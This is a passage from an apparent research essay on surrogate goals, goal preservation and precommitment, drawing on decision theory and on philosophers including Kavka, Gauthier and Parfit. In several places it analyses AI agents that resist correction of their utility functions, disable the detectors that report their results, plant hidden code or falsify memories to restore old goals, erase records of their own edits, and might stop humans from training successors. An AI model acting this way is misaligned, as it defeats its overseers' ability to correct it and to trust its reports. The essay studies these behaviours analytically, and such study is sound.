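Even then, the theorem protects the agent's conduct, not any particular piece of code. A realistic agent may rewrite itself, for example to run faster, if it goes on acting just as well. It might replace its aversion to spheres with a rule for conceding to sphere threats. This may make no difference as measured by U+V, but a threatener that inspects the code for a genuine aversion might no longer find one.

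The agent may also interfere with its evidence. Everitt and colleagues note that their chess-playing agent would not rewrite its goal of winning, but might still alter the program that reports whether it has won. Omohundro similarly notes that a chess robot whose goal is to maximize a register of its wins can increase the number directly. If the designers define V by what a sphere detector reports, the agent can escape a surrogate threat by switching off the detector. To prevent this, they would have to define V in terms of actual spheres.

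Goal preservation can also cause trouble for the designers. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist correction of a badly specified utility function, and that one whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns will want to stop the learning. Baumann's surrogate goal function, which would switch Alice to another object if platinum became cheap, could fail in this way. If Alice now minds only spheres and expects to mind something else later, she has a reason to prevent the switch. The designers would do better to give her one permanent goal that specifies which object matters in which circumstances.

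### When the threatener can see the deletion

Now suppose the threatener checks the agent's goals just before making the sphere and withdraws the threat if V is gone. A realistic agent deletes V, because it loses nothing by doing so, whether it judges by U or by U+V, and would lose 10 by conceding.

The agent still anticipates its successor's choices and judges them by its current goals. Only the threatener's response is different. Yudkowsky's argument for deletion relies on the same way of judging, so he and the defenders of goal preservation can agree about how the agent reasons. They can still reach opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about whether the sphere will exist if the agent stops caring about it.

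The agent may not know whether the threatener will withdraw, make the sphere anyway, or fall back on the default threat. If the threatener falls back on the default threat, the successor concedes and loses 10, which is no worse than conceding to the surrogate threat. Deletion therefore increases expected U+V only if the threatener is more than nine times as likely to withdraw as to make the sphere anyway.

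A threatener that is free to reconsider would withdraw rather than make a useless sphere, while one that has bound itself to punish every refusal would make it anyway. So V is, oddly, safest when the threatener is most firmly committed. An uncommitted threatener that knows the agent can openly delete V would presumably threaten U from the start.

The threatener could also threaten the default harm unless the agent deletes V, which falls under Bostrom's exception about other people's preferences. Judged by U+V, the agent has little reason to resist. Refusing risks a loss of 100, while complying only moves later threats from spheres to U, and the expected loss is 46 whether they target spheres or U. The agent would therefore give up V under threat, even though it would not delete V on its own initiative. Judged by U, complying raises the expected loss from each later threat by 40.

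### Changing goals to win trust

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) extend the exceptions about other agents into a general argument against fixed goals. They argue that an artificial general intelligence (an AI able to handle most kinds of problem) could often serve its present goals better by visibly changing them. It might do so to make promises and threats credible, to bargain harder or to resist blackmail.

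Miller and colleagues expect an agent to change its goals only if the change benefits it by its old goals. The agent could presumably adopt any behaviour that serves its old goals without changing them, but they answer that the change can itself be part of the better behaviour, because others treat the agent differently when they observe it. In most cases, they therefore also expect a change only if the agent cares how others treat it and others can at least partly observe its goals.

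Everitt and colleagues assume that last condition does not hold, so the two papers are compatible. The theorem describes agents whose goals nobody can inspect, while Miller and colleagues describe agents whose goals are partly visible.

One of their examples is very close to a surrogate goal. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible expects to meet enemies, so it publicly adopts a strong aversion to green paperclips. If the enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, they carry out a threat that is a gain under its original goal U, whereas Alice's sphere was merely harmless. People also make green paperclips for ordinary reasons, so the aversion would give the agent something to prevent even if no enemy appeared, much as Yudkowsky's remedy for deletion requires.

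An agent can protect other commitments by turning them into goals. For example, if a potential threatener gives itself a disutility of 6 for making a threat, a threat that used to be worth 5.2 is now worth −0.8, so the agent doesn't make it. The agent also doesn't want to remove the aversion, because its successor would then make threats, which the agent now counts as bad. If the refusal were only a policy, nothing in the agent's goals would stop it from dropping the policy to gain the 5.2.

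The same method can hold an agent to a commitment that has failed. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI adopting an enormous disutility for giving in to blackmail. In the running example, this disutility would have to exceed 90 to change the agent's response to the default threat. If it is 95, the agent counts conceding as a loss of 105 and refusing as a loss of 100, so it refuses. It won't remove the aversion, because its successor would then concede. The commitment may have deterred other threateners, but once this threat arrives, goal preservation makes the agent lose 100 by U instead of 10.

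Bargainers can trap each other in this way too. Miller and colleagues describe two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would find less than $80 unbearable can probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents bargaining with each other get nothing. If neither can see and respond to a change in the other, both will preserve their goals and therefore their demands.

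### A goal that guards the old goal

Miller and colleagues also consider how a changed agent might betray its original goal through steps that each look sensible at the time. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and both give equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Under their shared goals, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser has accepted two changes that each looked good to it, and now wants to get rid of paperclips.

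To prevent this, the agent could add a clause to its new goals that makes it extremely averse to any later change that is worse by the standard of its old goals. This clause would discourage only deletions that harm U, whereas Baumann's suggestion that the agent care about retaining U+V would discourage every deletion.

The table gives the losses with such a clause, excluding the penalty for breaking it. It uses the usual 60% concession rate before a threat, but afterwards the agent can respond in whatever way best serves its goals.

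| What the threatener would do after an open deletion | Loss by U (keep / delete) | Loss by U+V (keep / delete) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat yet: return to the default threat | 6 / 46 | 46 / 46 | Keeps V |
| No threat yet: give up | 6 / 0 | 46 / 0 | Deletes V |
| Surrogate threat made: carry it out anyway | 10 / 0 | 10 / 100 | Keeps V |
| Surrogate threat made: withdraw | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 | Deletes V |

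If the threatener would return to the default threat, keeping V and deleting it would otherwise be tied, and the clause breaks the tie in favor of keeping it. The clause would also prevent the deletion if the designers had given V extra weight to attract threats. If the threatener would give up, the clause lets the agent delete V, which even the designers should welcome.

A threatener that would withdraw if V were deleted is a harder case. Once the threat is made, deletion is better by both U and U+V, so the clause permits it. But a threatener that foresees the deletion will use the default threat from the start. To keep V useful, the clause would have to count how expecting a deletion changes what threateners do, as well as what the deletion achieves at the time.

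Miller and colleagues also point out that others will trust an agent's new goals less if its old goals make the new ones easier to reverse. The thumbtack maximiser has little reason to rely on an ally that may stop valuing thumbtacks the next time it changes its goals, and a threatener likewise has reason to doubt that an aversion to spheres will last.

The original agent may even prefer to cheat. It could pretend to change, or it could hide code that later restores its old goals. In the running example, a hidden switch that removed V just after a surrogate threat would reduce the loss measured by U from 10 to 0.

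But the modified agent doesn't want to go back. In the story that opens the paper, the AI suspects that its past self may have planted such a switch and falsified its memories, so it uses a lot of computing power to search for one. In the running example, if there is a 5% chance of a switch, the agent expects to lose an extra 4.5 per surrogate threat, measured by U+V, and should be willing to give up as much as that to remove the switch. The adopted goal does protect itself here, against the agent that adopted it. But the resources this protection uses make adopting the goal less attractive in the first place, and Miller and colleagues add that others will still worry about a hidden switch.

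How often an agent would change its goals depends on its neighbours. Miller and colleagues expect an AI that is far more powerful than everyone else to keep its goals, and an AI with a few powerful neighbours to make some changes. In extreme competition, where falling slightly behind means death, they think AIs might give up nearly everything they originally wanted to influence one another, unless they managed to coordinate. Agents need surrogate goals when others can hurt them, and the case for fixed goals is weakest in that situation.

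### Agents that fall short of the model

Everitt and colleagues assume an agent that maximises expected utility. Omohundro argues that self-improving AI systems will come to behave this way because other agents can exploit them if they don't. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere better. He expects a self-improving system to look for all such weaknesses in itself and remove them before anyone takes advantage, if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

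Bostrom doubts that the pressure is so general. He considers an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability, so that a clever bookmaker could offer it a set of bets that guarantees it an overall loss. If the agent doesn't expect to meet such bookmakers, or has a general policy of not betting, it loses little by leaving its beliefs as they are and saves some effort.

Agents that need surrogate goals expect to meet opponents who will look for weaknesses, so the pressure Omohundro describes should be stronger for them. But that pressure doesn't favour V, because U and U+V are both consistent. Suppose an agent has only half adopted its surrogate goal, so that it dreads spheres on some occasions and is indifferent to them on others. It could remove the inconsistency by always caring about spheres or by never caring about them. Consistency gives it no reason to prefer either, and the theorem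 applies only once the agent has settled on a utility function.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do. Everitt and colleagues say future work should relax this assumption, and Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives reasons to think it could fail for AI systems built by machine learning. Salib accepts that AIs would want to preserve their goals, and argues that they would therefore hesitate to create more capable successors, which might have different goals and be powerful enough to achieve them.

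Training a successor on the same objective would not preserve an AI's goals. Salib imagines an AI trained to make paperclips that has come to value bending metal instead, because bending metal earned it rewards. It trains a more capable successor on the same objective, and the successor discovers casting and learns to value that. The successor is an improvement by the training objective but a dangerous failure by the first AI's actual goals. The first AI can't copy its goals directly either, because they are spread across billions of parameters in a form that it can't read. Salib concludes that such an AI would put off improving itself until it had learned to align its successors, which he thinks is harder than making them more capable.

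Salib's argument gives the agent a different reason to leave V alone, which is that the edit might go wrong. Suppose the agent expects one threat, and every threatener would give up if the agent deleted V. Measured by U+V, deletion would then save it 46. But if a botched edit would lose it 1,000, a 5% chance of one would make deletion a mistake. This caution protects V even in the case where a realistic agent with full knowledge would delete it. But it would equally discourage an agent from adopting V, so in systems like these the designers would probably have to supply the surrogate. The protection would also last only until the agent learned to edit its goals safely.

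Caution does not help if someone else trains the successor. Salib thinks a few capable AIs might coordinate to avoid improving themselves, but that humans would probably keep building new ones unless the AIs stopped them. Each new round of training could change V without anyone deciding to remove it. Salib describes an AI that researchers trained to open chests with keys, in an environment where keys were always scarce. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Training on sphere threats might similarly produce an AI that concedes whenever anyone mentions platinum, or one that ignores any threat worded differently from its training examples. The AI would then protect whatever it had learned as carefully as it would have protected V.

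## Whether it is rational to keep a disposition that was rational to acquire

An agent that has no objection to threats may still refuse to make them because others treat it better when they know it will never threaten them. Such a refusal is a disposition, a settled tendency to act in a certain way, rather than a goal, so goal preservation doesn't protect it. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether someone who had good reason to acquire a disposition should also act on it when doing so makes them worse off. They wrote mainly about people, who can't easily change their dispositions, and some of their arguments depend on that difficulty.

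### A refusal that has already paid off

Suppose some agents run a joint venture and admit only agents known never to make threats. Joining is worth 8 to a new member. Once inside, the member could threaten a partner, as the threatener does in the running example, for an expected gain of 5.2.

| What the agent does | From the venture | From the threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopts the refusal, and stays outside | 0 | 0 | 0 |
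| Adopts the refusal and keeps it | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Adopts it, then drops it unseen after joining | 8 | 5.2 | 13.2 |
| Plans to drop it, and the partners find out in time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent did well to adopt the refusal, and nothing has gone wrong since. But the 8 is now safe, and the agent gives up 5.2 by passing up the threat. Should the agent act on the refusal while it is in place, and should it remove the refusal if it can? Someone could consistently answer yes to both, since it may be sensible to remove a disposition but wrong to act against it before then.

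An agent that planned from the start to remove the disposition would benefit only if its partners had less than about a 39% chance of discovering the plan. The philosophers are mostly interested in agents that can't count on deceiving anyone.

### Intending what one will have no reason to do

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because its rival would probably detect a bluff. If the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because doing so would kill millions of innocent people. Kavka argues that it is still right to form the intention, because it will very likely prevent the attack. Intentions normally matter because of the acts they lead to, but this one matters because of its effect on the rival.

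But if the nation is rational and moral, and knows that it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, it can't form the intention to retaliate just by deciding to. It would have to corrupt itself first. Kavka compares this with making a threat credible by handing the decision to someone known to be vengeful, or to a machine programmed to retaliate automatically. He points out that a person's future self can serve the same purpose. For example, the person might enter a re-education programme and hope to come out with the necessary values. An AI agent that can rewrite itself doesn't have to rely on hope, because it can program its future self to retaliate automatically.

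Kavka argues that it can be wrong for a partly corrupt agent to reform itself, because it would lose the intention that is preventing a disaster. This argument against removing a disposition applies only while the disposition still has something to prevent.

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), Kavka moves the problem from morality to self-interest and puts the benefit before the cost, as in the venture. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and the money will be in your account by morning. You are free to change your mind once you have it.

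A day's illness is worth enduring for a million dollars. But you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. If you plan to change your mind after midnight, you don't intend to drink, and at most you intend to form that intention. Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, just as they can't believe whatever they like, because their reasons for action limit their intentions. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, a later paper on the puzzle, reports wide though not universal agreement that ordinary rational agents couldn't form this intention just by deciding to.

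Kavka's reasoning implies that once a venture member's 8 is safe, it has no reason to refrain from making the threat, and no reason to keep a disposition to refrain. A rational agent can foresee this, so it can't sincerely intend to refrain, and partners who can read its intentions will turn it away.

The billionaire's contract in Kavka's toxin puzzle rules out certain tricks, such as paying a hypnotist to implant the intention or hiring a hitman to punish you if you don't drink. Self-modification is a similar trick, because an agent that can write a disposition into itself avoids Kavka's difficulty about forming the intention. It can also erase the disposition at one minute past midnight. An agent that planned to do this would be paid if the scanner checked only for the disposition, but not if it also checked for plans to erase the disposition.

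### Keeping an assurance that has worked

David Gauthier thinks you should drink the toxin. His view, constrained maximization, is that an agent can serve its own interests best by accepting limits on how it pursues them. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh summarises Gauthier as arguing that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards others who share it, because having it gives an agent the highest utility it can get in practice. Gauthier also holds that once an agent has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

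Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, gives the example of two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. You will help me harvest next week only if you believe that I will help you the week after. But I am about to sell the farm and retire to Florida, so once I have had your help, I will have nothing to gain by returning it. If I decide each act by its consequences from that moment on, I can't sincerely promise to help, and we both harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that I have been reasoning badly. He argues that a way of deliberating should count as rational if using it makes my life go best, taking into account both the acts it selects and the opportunities it opens.

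Gauthier thinks I should honour an assurance if I now expect to do better by honouring it than if I had never given it, and that otherwise I may break it. If I forget about an important interview and promise to meet you at that time, I may break the promise, because keeping it would leave me worse off than never having made it. If I offer you $100 for something worth that much to me, and then learn that you would have taken $50, I should still pay the $100, because I am better off than if I had made no offer.

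The venture passes this test easily. A member that keeps its refusal to threaten has 8, and it would have had nothing without that refusal. So it should pass up the threat, even if it later realises that a less restrictive promise would also have got it into the venture. Gauthier doesn't discuss deleting a disposition, but removing the refusal to threaten a partner would break the assurance as much as making the threat directly. An agent that gave its assurance sincerely can't have intended to do either.

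He replies to people who think it mad to drink the toxin that they would accept far worse arrangements. If the billionaire agreed, they would gladly spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube in their mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin in the morning. It would be better to make up their minds to drink it and skip the uncomfortable night. This is the argument for keeping a commitment without binding oneself to it, and it works only for someone who won't later change their mind.

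Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice also relies on an agent's relationship with its later self. In *Rethinking rational cooperation*, he argues that rational agents can coordinate with their future selves and follow plans they have deliberately adopted. Updateless decision theory is a later, related idea. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), he argues that people have to settle for second best under the standard theory because it lets them treat a rule as no more than a maxim.

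The later self needs a reason to follow the plan. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen's answer is that it has one when resolute choice leads to the best outcome for the earlier and later selves together. The plan must be defensible both when the agent adopts it and when the agent acts on it, and the defence is that planning saves resources that the agent values at both times. Suppose the partners would admit an agent without resolve only if it first bought a lock costing 1. That agent would end up with 7, while a resolute agent would end up with 8.

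So a resolute agent should act on its refusal, but it is harder to say whether it should remove the refusal. The agent has already made the saving when the threat becomes available, and its later self keeps the saving either way. The later self has a reason to keep the refusal if it thinks of itself as a party to the plan, but not if it thinks of itself as a newcomer who already has 8. McClennen's account also allows the earlier self's plan to shape what the later self prefers. An AI agent could do this literally, by turning the refusal into a goal.

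Gauthier allows even a resolute agent to change its mind if it misunderstood the situation when it gave the assurance, if the situation has since changed in some important way, or if its values or priorities have changed. He says he will not pursue the matter in the essay. He also disagrees about the toxin puzzle with Michael Bratman, whose *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* he calls a major study of intention and deliberation.

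The allowance for changed values is reasonable for people, whose values mostly change for reasons unrelated to escaping a promise. But a self-modifying agent could make itself care more about the contested resource, then cite its new priorities as grounds for reconsidering. To prevent this, one would have to disallow value changes the agent made in order to escape, or judge the changes themselves by whether they were compatible with the assurance. Gauthier's test seems to support the second approach, because deliberately changing one's values is also an act.

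### Threats that fail, and refusals to yield

Gauthier once treated threats the same way as assurances. In "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984), he argued that if it was rational to make a threat, it is rational to carry it out when it fails. In the running example, a threat is worth 5.2 in advance, so on this view the threatener would be right to make it and, if the target refused, to carry it out at a loss of 2.

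Gauthier abandons this position in 1994. When a threat fails, the threatener learns that making it was a mistake. If it carries the threat out, it ends up with −2, whereas it would have had 0 if it had not made the threat. So carrying out the threat isn't rational, and a rational agent that foresees this can't sincerely make the threat. A farmer who has received help doesn't learn that giving the assurance was a mistake, because the assurance worked as intended.

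Section 5.2 assumes that a member of the venture would always carry out a threat if the other side didn't give in. An agent that reasons like the later Gauthier can't sincerely promise to do that for a single threat, so it would be tempted to drop its refusal only if it had some way to bind itself. Self-modification gives it one, so the ability that lets the agent drop its refusal also makes dropping it worthwhile.

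A policy may also justify carrying out a failed threat. Gauthier allows that a firm may have good reason to retaliate against every price-cutter, even when a particular retaliation loses money, if the policy as a whole leaves the firm better off than having none. In the running example, ten threats would gain 60 from six concessions and lose 8 from four refusals. The policy gains 52 overall, so carrying out each failed threat passes the test. Gauthier adds that other agents may rationally respond with a policy of resisting threats, and that threats might never be rational among fully rational people.

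An agent that refuses to make threats as a policy also has reason to keep refusing when a venture is risky. Suppose a venture has an 80% chance of paying 10.5 and a 20% chance of losing 2, which still averages 8. On Gauthier's 1984 view, an unlucky member should keep its refusal, because giving the assurance was reasonable at the time. On his 1994 test for a single assurance, a member that ends up with −2 would have been better off never joining, so it is free to threaten. Partners would then have to fear threats from the members who had lost money. If the agent refuses to threaten as a policy across ten such ventures, it can expect a total of 80 and should keep the refusal even in the ventures that fail.

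A refusal to yield to threats differs from a refusal to make them in when the agent has to honour it. The agent honours a refusal to make threats after the refusal has worked. It is already in the venture, and it gives up a gain of 5.2 but still has its 8. It has to honour a refusal to yield only when someone has threatened it anyway, and it then risks losing 100 to avoid losing 10. Gauthier draws the same contrast between assurances and threats. An agent has to make a choice that leaves it worse off if its assurance succeeds, but not if its threat succeeds. A refusal to yield is like a threat in this respect.

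Under Gauthier's later test, an agent that would otherwise have conceded shouldn't resist a single default threat, because it would lose 100 by resisting and only 10 by conceding. If the threatener carries out one threat, a policy of resistance breaks even only if it has deterred nine others, to each of which the agent would have conceded 10. If the harm were 1,000, the policy would have to have deterred 99. Gauthier similarly argues that no rational policy can include an "apocalyptic" threat, one so disastrous to carry out that it would wipe out everything gained from the policy.

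The pressure to revise is also much greater, at 90 compared with 5.2. The partners in the venture will try to stop the agent from dropping its refusal to threaten, because they would lose if it did, whereas a threatener gains if the agent drops its refusal to yield and will try to help it do so.

### Good dispositions and bad acts

Derek Parfit accepts that it can be rational to acquire dispositions like these, but denies that this makes it rational to act on them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines that a robber threatens to shoot Parfit's children one by one unless Parfit opens the safe. If Parfit opens it, the robber will probably kill them all anyway to avoid being identified. So Parfit takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children, so the robber should go ahead and kill them. The robber can no longer get anything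 by threats, so he might as well leave. Parfit calls this rational irrationality, because it was rational to take the drug even though what he does under its influence is irrational.

Gauthier objected that the crazy behaviour was rational too, because it convinced the robber. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) therefore changes the story so that the robber sees the victim take the drug and knows what it does. Burning his manuscripts now achieves nothing, but it still results from an advantageous disposition, so it seems to be rational on Gauthier's view. David Lewis took a similar view of nuclear deterrence in *Devils Bargains*, siding with Kavka against Gauthier.

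In the paper's main example, you and I are stranded on a desert island, and neither of us can deceive the other. You become a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out threats, and try to enslave me by threatening to set off a bomb. I become a threat-ignorer, because that is my only way to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. Parfit thinks it would be absurd to say that I should rationally refuse.

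He considers three rules that Gauthier might use to decide when acting on a disposition is rational:

- (A) It was reasonable, on acquiring the disposition, to expect it to make one's life go better.
- (B) There is still reason to believe that acquiring it has made one's life go better, counting past and future together.
- (C) There is reason to believe that having it now is making one's life go better.

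| Situation | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to threaten, after joining the venture | Act on it | Act on it | Don't |
| Refusal to yield, which has never deterred anyone | Act on it | Don't | Don't |
| Refusal to yield, which has deterred twenty threats | Act on it | Act on it | Don't |

The table assumes that the agent expects no more ventures and no more threats. Gauthier began with rule A and retreated to rule B, which gives the same answers here as the test in *Assure and Threaten*. The last row shows Parfit's objection to rule B. Suppose my disposition to ignore threats once saved my life, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. If I hand over the coconut, I will soon be free. Parfit sees no reason why I should die out of loyalty to a disposition because it was useful in the past.

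Rule C avoids this result, but it also lets the venture's member make its threat. Parfit says that Gauthier has shown, at most, that trustworthiness benefits us while we are negotiating agreements. Sometimes we are negotiating a new agreement when the time comes to keep an old one, and then rule C requires us to keep the old one. For example, if the member hoped to join another venture worth 8, and thought that making the threat would reduce its chance of admission by more than 65 percentage points, it would do better to keep its refusal.

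### When the disposition is easy to remove

Parfit's answer about losing a disposition makes his answer about acting on it persuasive. When the rescue party lands, it is clearly rational for me to lose my disposition to ignore threats if I can. If keeping it would be irrational, it is hard to see why acting on it would be rational. Parfit considers whether Gauthier could reply that someone who can't lose a disposition isn't irrational in keeping it. Gauthier could at least say this about people. But an agent that can delete the disposition at any moment chooses to keep it, so it would have to justify that choice when the bomb is already armed.

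The same weakness affects Gauthier's reply to Hume's "sensible knave", who generally keeps his promises but takes advantage of the exceptions. Parfit quotes Gauthier as saying that a person who is really disposed to keep her promises cannot take advantage of the exceptions. Parfit doubts this even of people, who might lose a disposition just long enough to break a promise. A self-modifying agent could do this routinely. Parfit also observes that Gauthier compares only permanent dispositions. A permanent refusal is worth 8, and one that lapses unnoticed after admission is worth 13.2.

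Self-modification also weakens part of Parfit's argument. In *Reasons and Persons*, he describes Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed, which she considers irrational, but without the desire her work would bore her and she would be worse off overall. She therefore thinks the bad days are worth it. If Kate could turn her desire down every evening and back up in the morning, she could avoid them. A self-modifying agent can adjust its desires this way, so Parfit's excuse for occasionally acting against one's own interests mostly disappears.

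All this assumes that nobody foresees the revision. Parfit generally grants Gauthier that people can't deceive one another. If the partners can detect both the agent's refusal and its readiness to revise itself, a refusal it would later drop is worth nothing. The agent then needs a second disposition, never to remove the refusal. But once it has joined, removing both would also gain it 5.2. Adding more dispositions of this kind doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could gain by removing those too. So the agent must either make the removal impossible, perhaps with the help of others who can check on it, or change what it believes about rationality.

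Parfit considers changing the belief that keeping a costly promise is irrational. If trustworthy people do better, and people can't be trustworthy while they hold this belief, then they have a self-interested reason to give it up. They would need hypnotists to change the belief and make them forget the treatment, since nobody can keep a belief while remembering that they acquired it only because it was useful. An AI agent might change its belief with a single edit, provided that it also erased any record from which its later self could work out what had happened.

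Parfit insists that this wouldn't make the new belief true, and he credits the decisive objection to Shelly Kagan. If the theory of self-interest is true, a belief that contradicts it is false, however useful, and if the theory is false, its recommendation doesn't support the belief. Whether or not the belief is true, the partners in the venture need the agent to hold it when 5.2 is on offer, and to keep holding it even if the agent thinks of Kagan's objection itself.

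## The view that an updateless agent keeps its policy without binding itself

Gauthier and Parfit treat keeping a disposition as a separate decision, which an agent faces after acquiring the disposition and perhaps already benefiting from it. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes that decision. An updateless agent works out which policy is best across all the situations it might meet. When one of them arises, it follows that policy without reconsidering whether another action would now be better. Such an agent could keep a bargaining commitment without a lock, an added goal or a useful false belief.

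### Choosing a policy instead of an act

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, illustrates the idea with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low and may show it to Bob. Bob then states the probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that probability in dollars. Bob does best by stating what he believes. He is also good at working out how Alice thinks.

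An updateless Alice hides a low card even while she is looking at it, and even if she will play only once. If she shows it, Bob says zero and she loses nothing. If she hides it, at best he says 50%, which loses her 25 cents. But if Alice is the sort of player who shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws one. Her average loss is then 50 cents, compared with 25 cents if she always hides the card.

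An agent that follows causal decision theory shows it. Such an agent judges each act by what the act will bring about, given everything the agent now knows. The two rules are:

Causal: choose the act a that maximises Σ P(o | x, do(a)) · U(o).

Updateless: choose the policy π that maximises Σ P₀(o | do(D = π)) · U(o), then perform π(x).

Each sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and U measures how good each outcome is. The agent has observed x. P is its present beliefs, and P₀ is its beliefs before it observed anything. The expression do(a) means that the agent sets its act to a without changing anything the act doesn't cause. D is the output of the agent's decision procedure, and a policy π specifies what to do after each possible observation.

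*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) traces the differences between these rules to two ideas. One is policy selection. The agent decides which policy is best without using x, then uses x to look up what to do, which is why x appears only at the end of the updateless rule. Soares and Fallenstein see Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* as a forerunner. Gauthier makes an exception for single assurances that turn out badly, but an updateless agent does so only if the exception was part of the best policy.

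The other idea explains why the updateless rule contains D. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal agent treats the copy's choice as fixed. If it thinks the copy will cooperate with probability p, it expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. The copy reasons identically, and each gets 1. An updateless agent notices that a single procedure produces both choices. Both players will do whatever that procedure returns, so the agent cooperates and gets 2.

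Cooperating can be the better choice even if the other player isn't a perfect copy of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict its choice with 90% accuracy. If they cooperate when they predict it will cooperate and defect otherwise, the AI's expected payoff is 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. Cooperating remains better as long as their accuracy is above 75%.

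*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) builds a closely related theory on the same idea, that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Nobody has worked out in general how to do this. If the agent's code will return "concede", then the supposition that it returns "refuse" is a logical contradiction, and it isn't clear what would follow from it. Soares and Fallenstein say that no fully satisfactory account of such reasoning exists, and *Embedded Agency* still lists it as an open problem four years later. In simple cases like the copy, though, people readily agree on what an updateless agent would do.

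### The running example at the level of policies

Suppose the threatener can read the target's policy before choosing a threat, and that it loses 1.9 if it carries out a surrogate threat and 2 if it carries out a default threat. The target cares only about U and compares policies before anyone has threatened it.

| Target's policy | What threateners do | Expected loss by U |
|---|---|---|
| Concede to 60% of threats of either kind | Make the surrogate threat | 6 |
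| Concede to 60% of default threats and ignore surrogate threats | Make the default threat | 46 |
| Refuse every threat | Give up, except for a share s who threaten anyway | 100s |

Taking spheres seriously leaves the target 40 better off than ignoring them, and the target can see this without caring about spheres. Refusing every threat is better still if fewer than 6% of threateners would threaten anyway, assuming those threateners would choose the default threat and carry it out. This assumption seems reasonable because someone who threatens an agent known to refuse presumably wants to hurt it or make an example of it, which a sphere would not do.

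The target can do slightly better than a flat refusal by conceding to 16% of threats, just under the one sixth at which making threats starts to benefit the threatener. It then loses about 86 to each threatener who threatens it anyway, so this policy beats the surrogate policy only as long as their share stays below about 7%. The target could also keep the surrogate policy and lower both concession rates to 20%, which would reduce its loss from 6 to 2. But the threatener's gain would fall from 5.24 to 0.48, which would give it a reason to hold out or to punish the target, as Baumann feared.

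An updateless target acts as though it had a surrogate goal only if it expects enough threateners to be stubborn. It has to base that expectation on its early beliefs, which may be poor. A threatener that is also updateless may try to adopt a policy of stubbornness before the target settles on its own policy.

Suppose the target has chosen the surrogate policy, and a threatener now announces that it will make a sphere. The target would lose 10 units of U by conceding and nothing by refusing. It still makes its random draw and hands over the resource 60% of the time.

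An updateless agent's ability to rewrite itself doesn't change this, because editing its own code is an act and its policy covers all its acts. If the target plans to concede, but also plans to rewrite itself into an agent that refuses as soon as somebody mentions a sphere, it has in effect adopted the policy of ignoring surrogate threats. A threatener that can read the plan will make the default threat, and the plan scores 46.

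This depends on the threatener being able to read the plan. If the threatener is unlikely enough to notice the planned rewrite, the rewrite scores better than honest concession, as with secretly deleting a surrogate goal. An updateless target would then adopt the plan from the start. Updatelessness therefore supports only commitments that others can check, or at least predict fairly well.

A refusal to make threats works out similarly. Partners in the joint venture who can read policies will turn away an agent that plans to threaten them after joining, so an updateless member passes up the 5.2 when its chance comes. (McClennen's resolute agent would do the same, but out of loyalty to a plan that it shares with its earlier self.)

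In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann argues that if the best policy for U is to act like an agent with the goal U+V whenever someone threatens V, an updateless agent will do that without what he calls "hacky" changes to its goals. He therefore thinks Yudkowsky's argument for deletion doesn't apply to such an agent. Its goals never come to include a dread of spheres, so it has nothing to delete, and the loss of 46 measured by U+V never arises.

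The updateless agent still has to convince the threatener that it will follow its policy. A threatener that inspects the agent will find no aversion to spheres, so it has to believe that the agent will give up something valuable to prevent an event the agent doesn't mind. That may well be harder to believe than that the agent has an unusual goal.

DiGiovanni would still call the agent's resolution to follow updateless decision theory a commitment. For an agent built to be updateless, this is mostly a question of words. An agent that starts with another decision theory would need a reason to switch that holds by its original standard.

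### Why a causal agent would rewrite itself

A causal agent that expects to bargain does have such a reason. Soares and Fallenstein show this with an agent that can rewrite itself before it is copied and faces its copy in the prisoner's dilemma. If it remains causal, both copies will defect and it will get 1. If it turns itself into an agent that cooperates with its copy, both will cooperate and it will get 2. The rewrite causes the copy's behaviour as well as its own, so a causal agent counts the benefit and makes the change.

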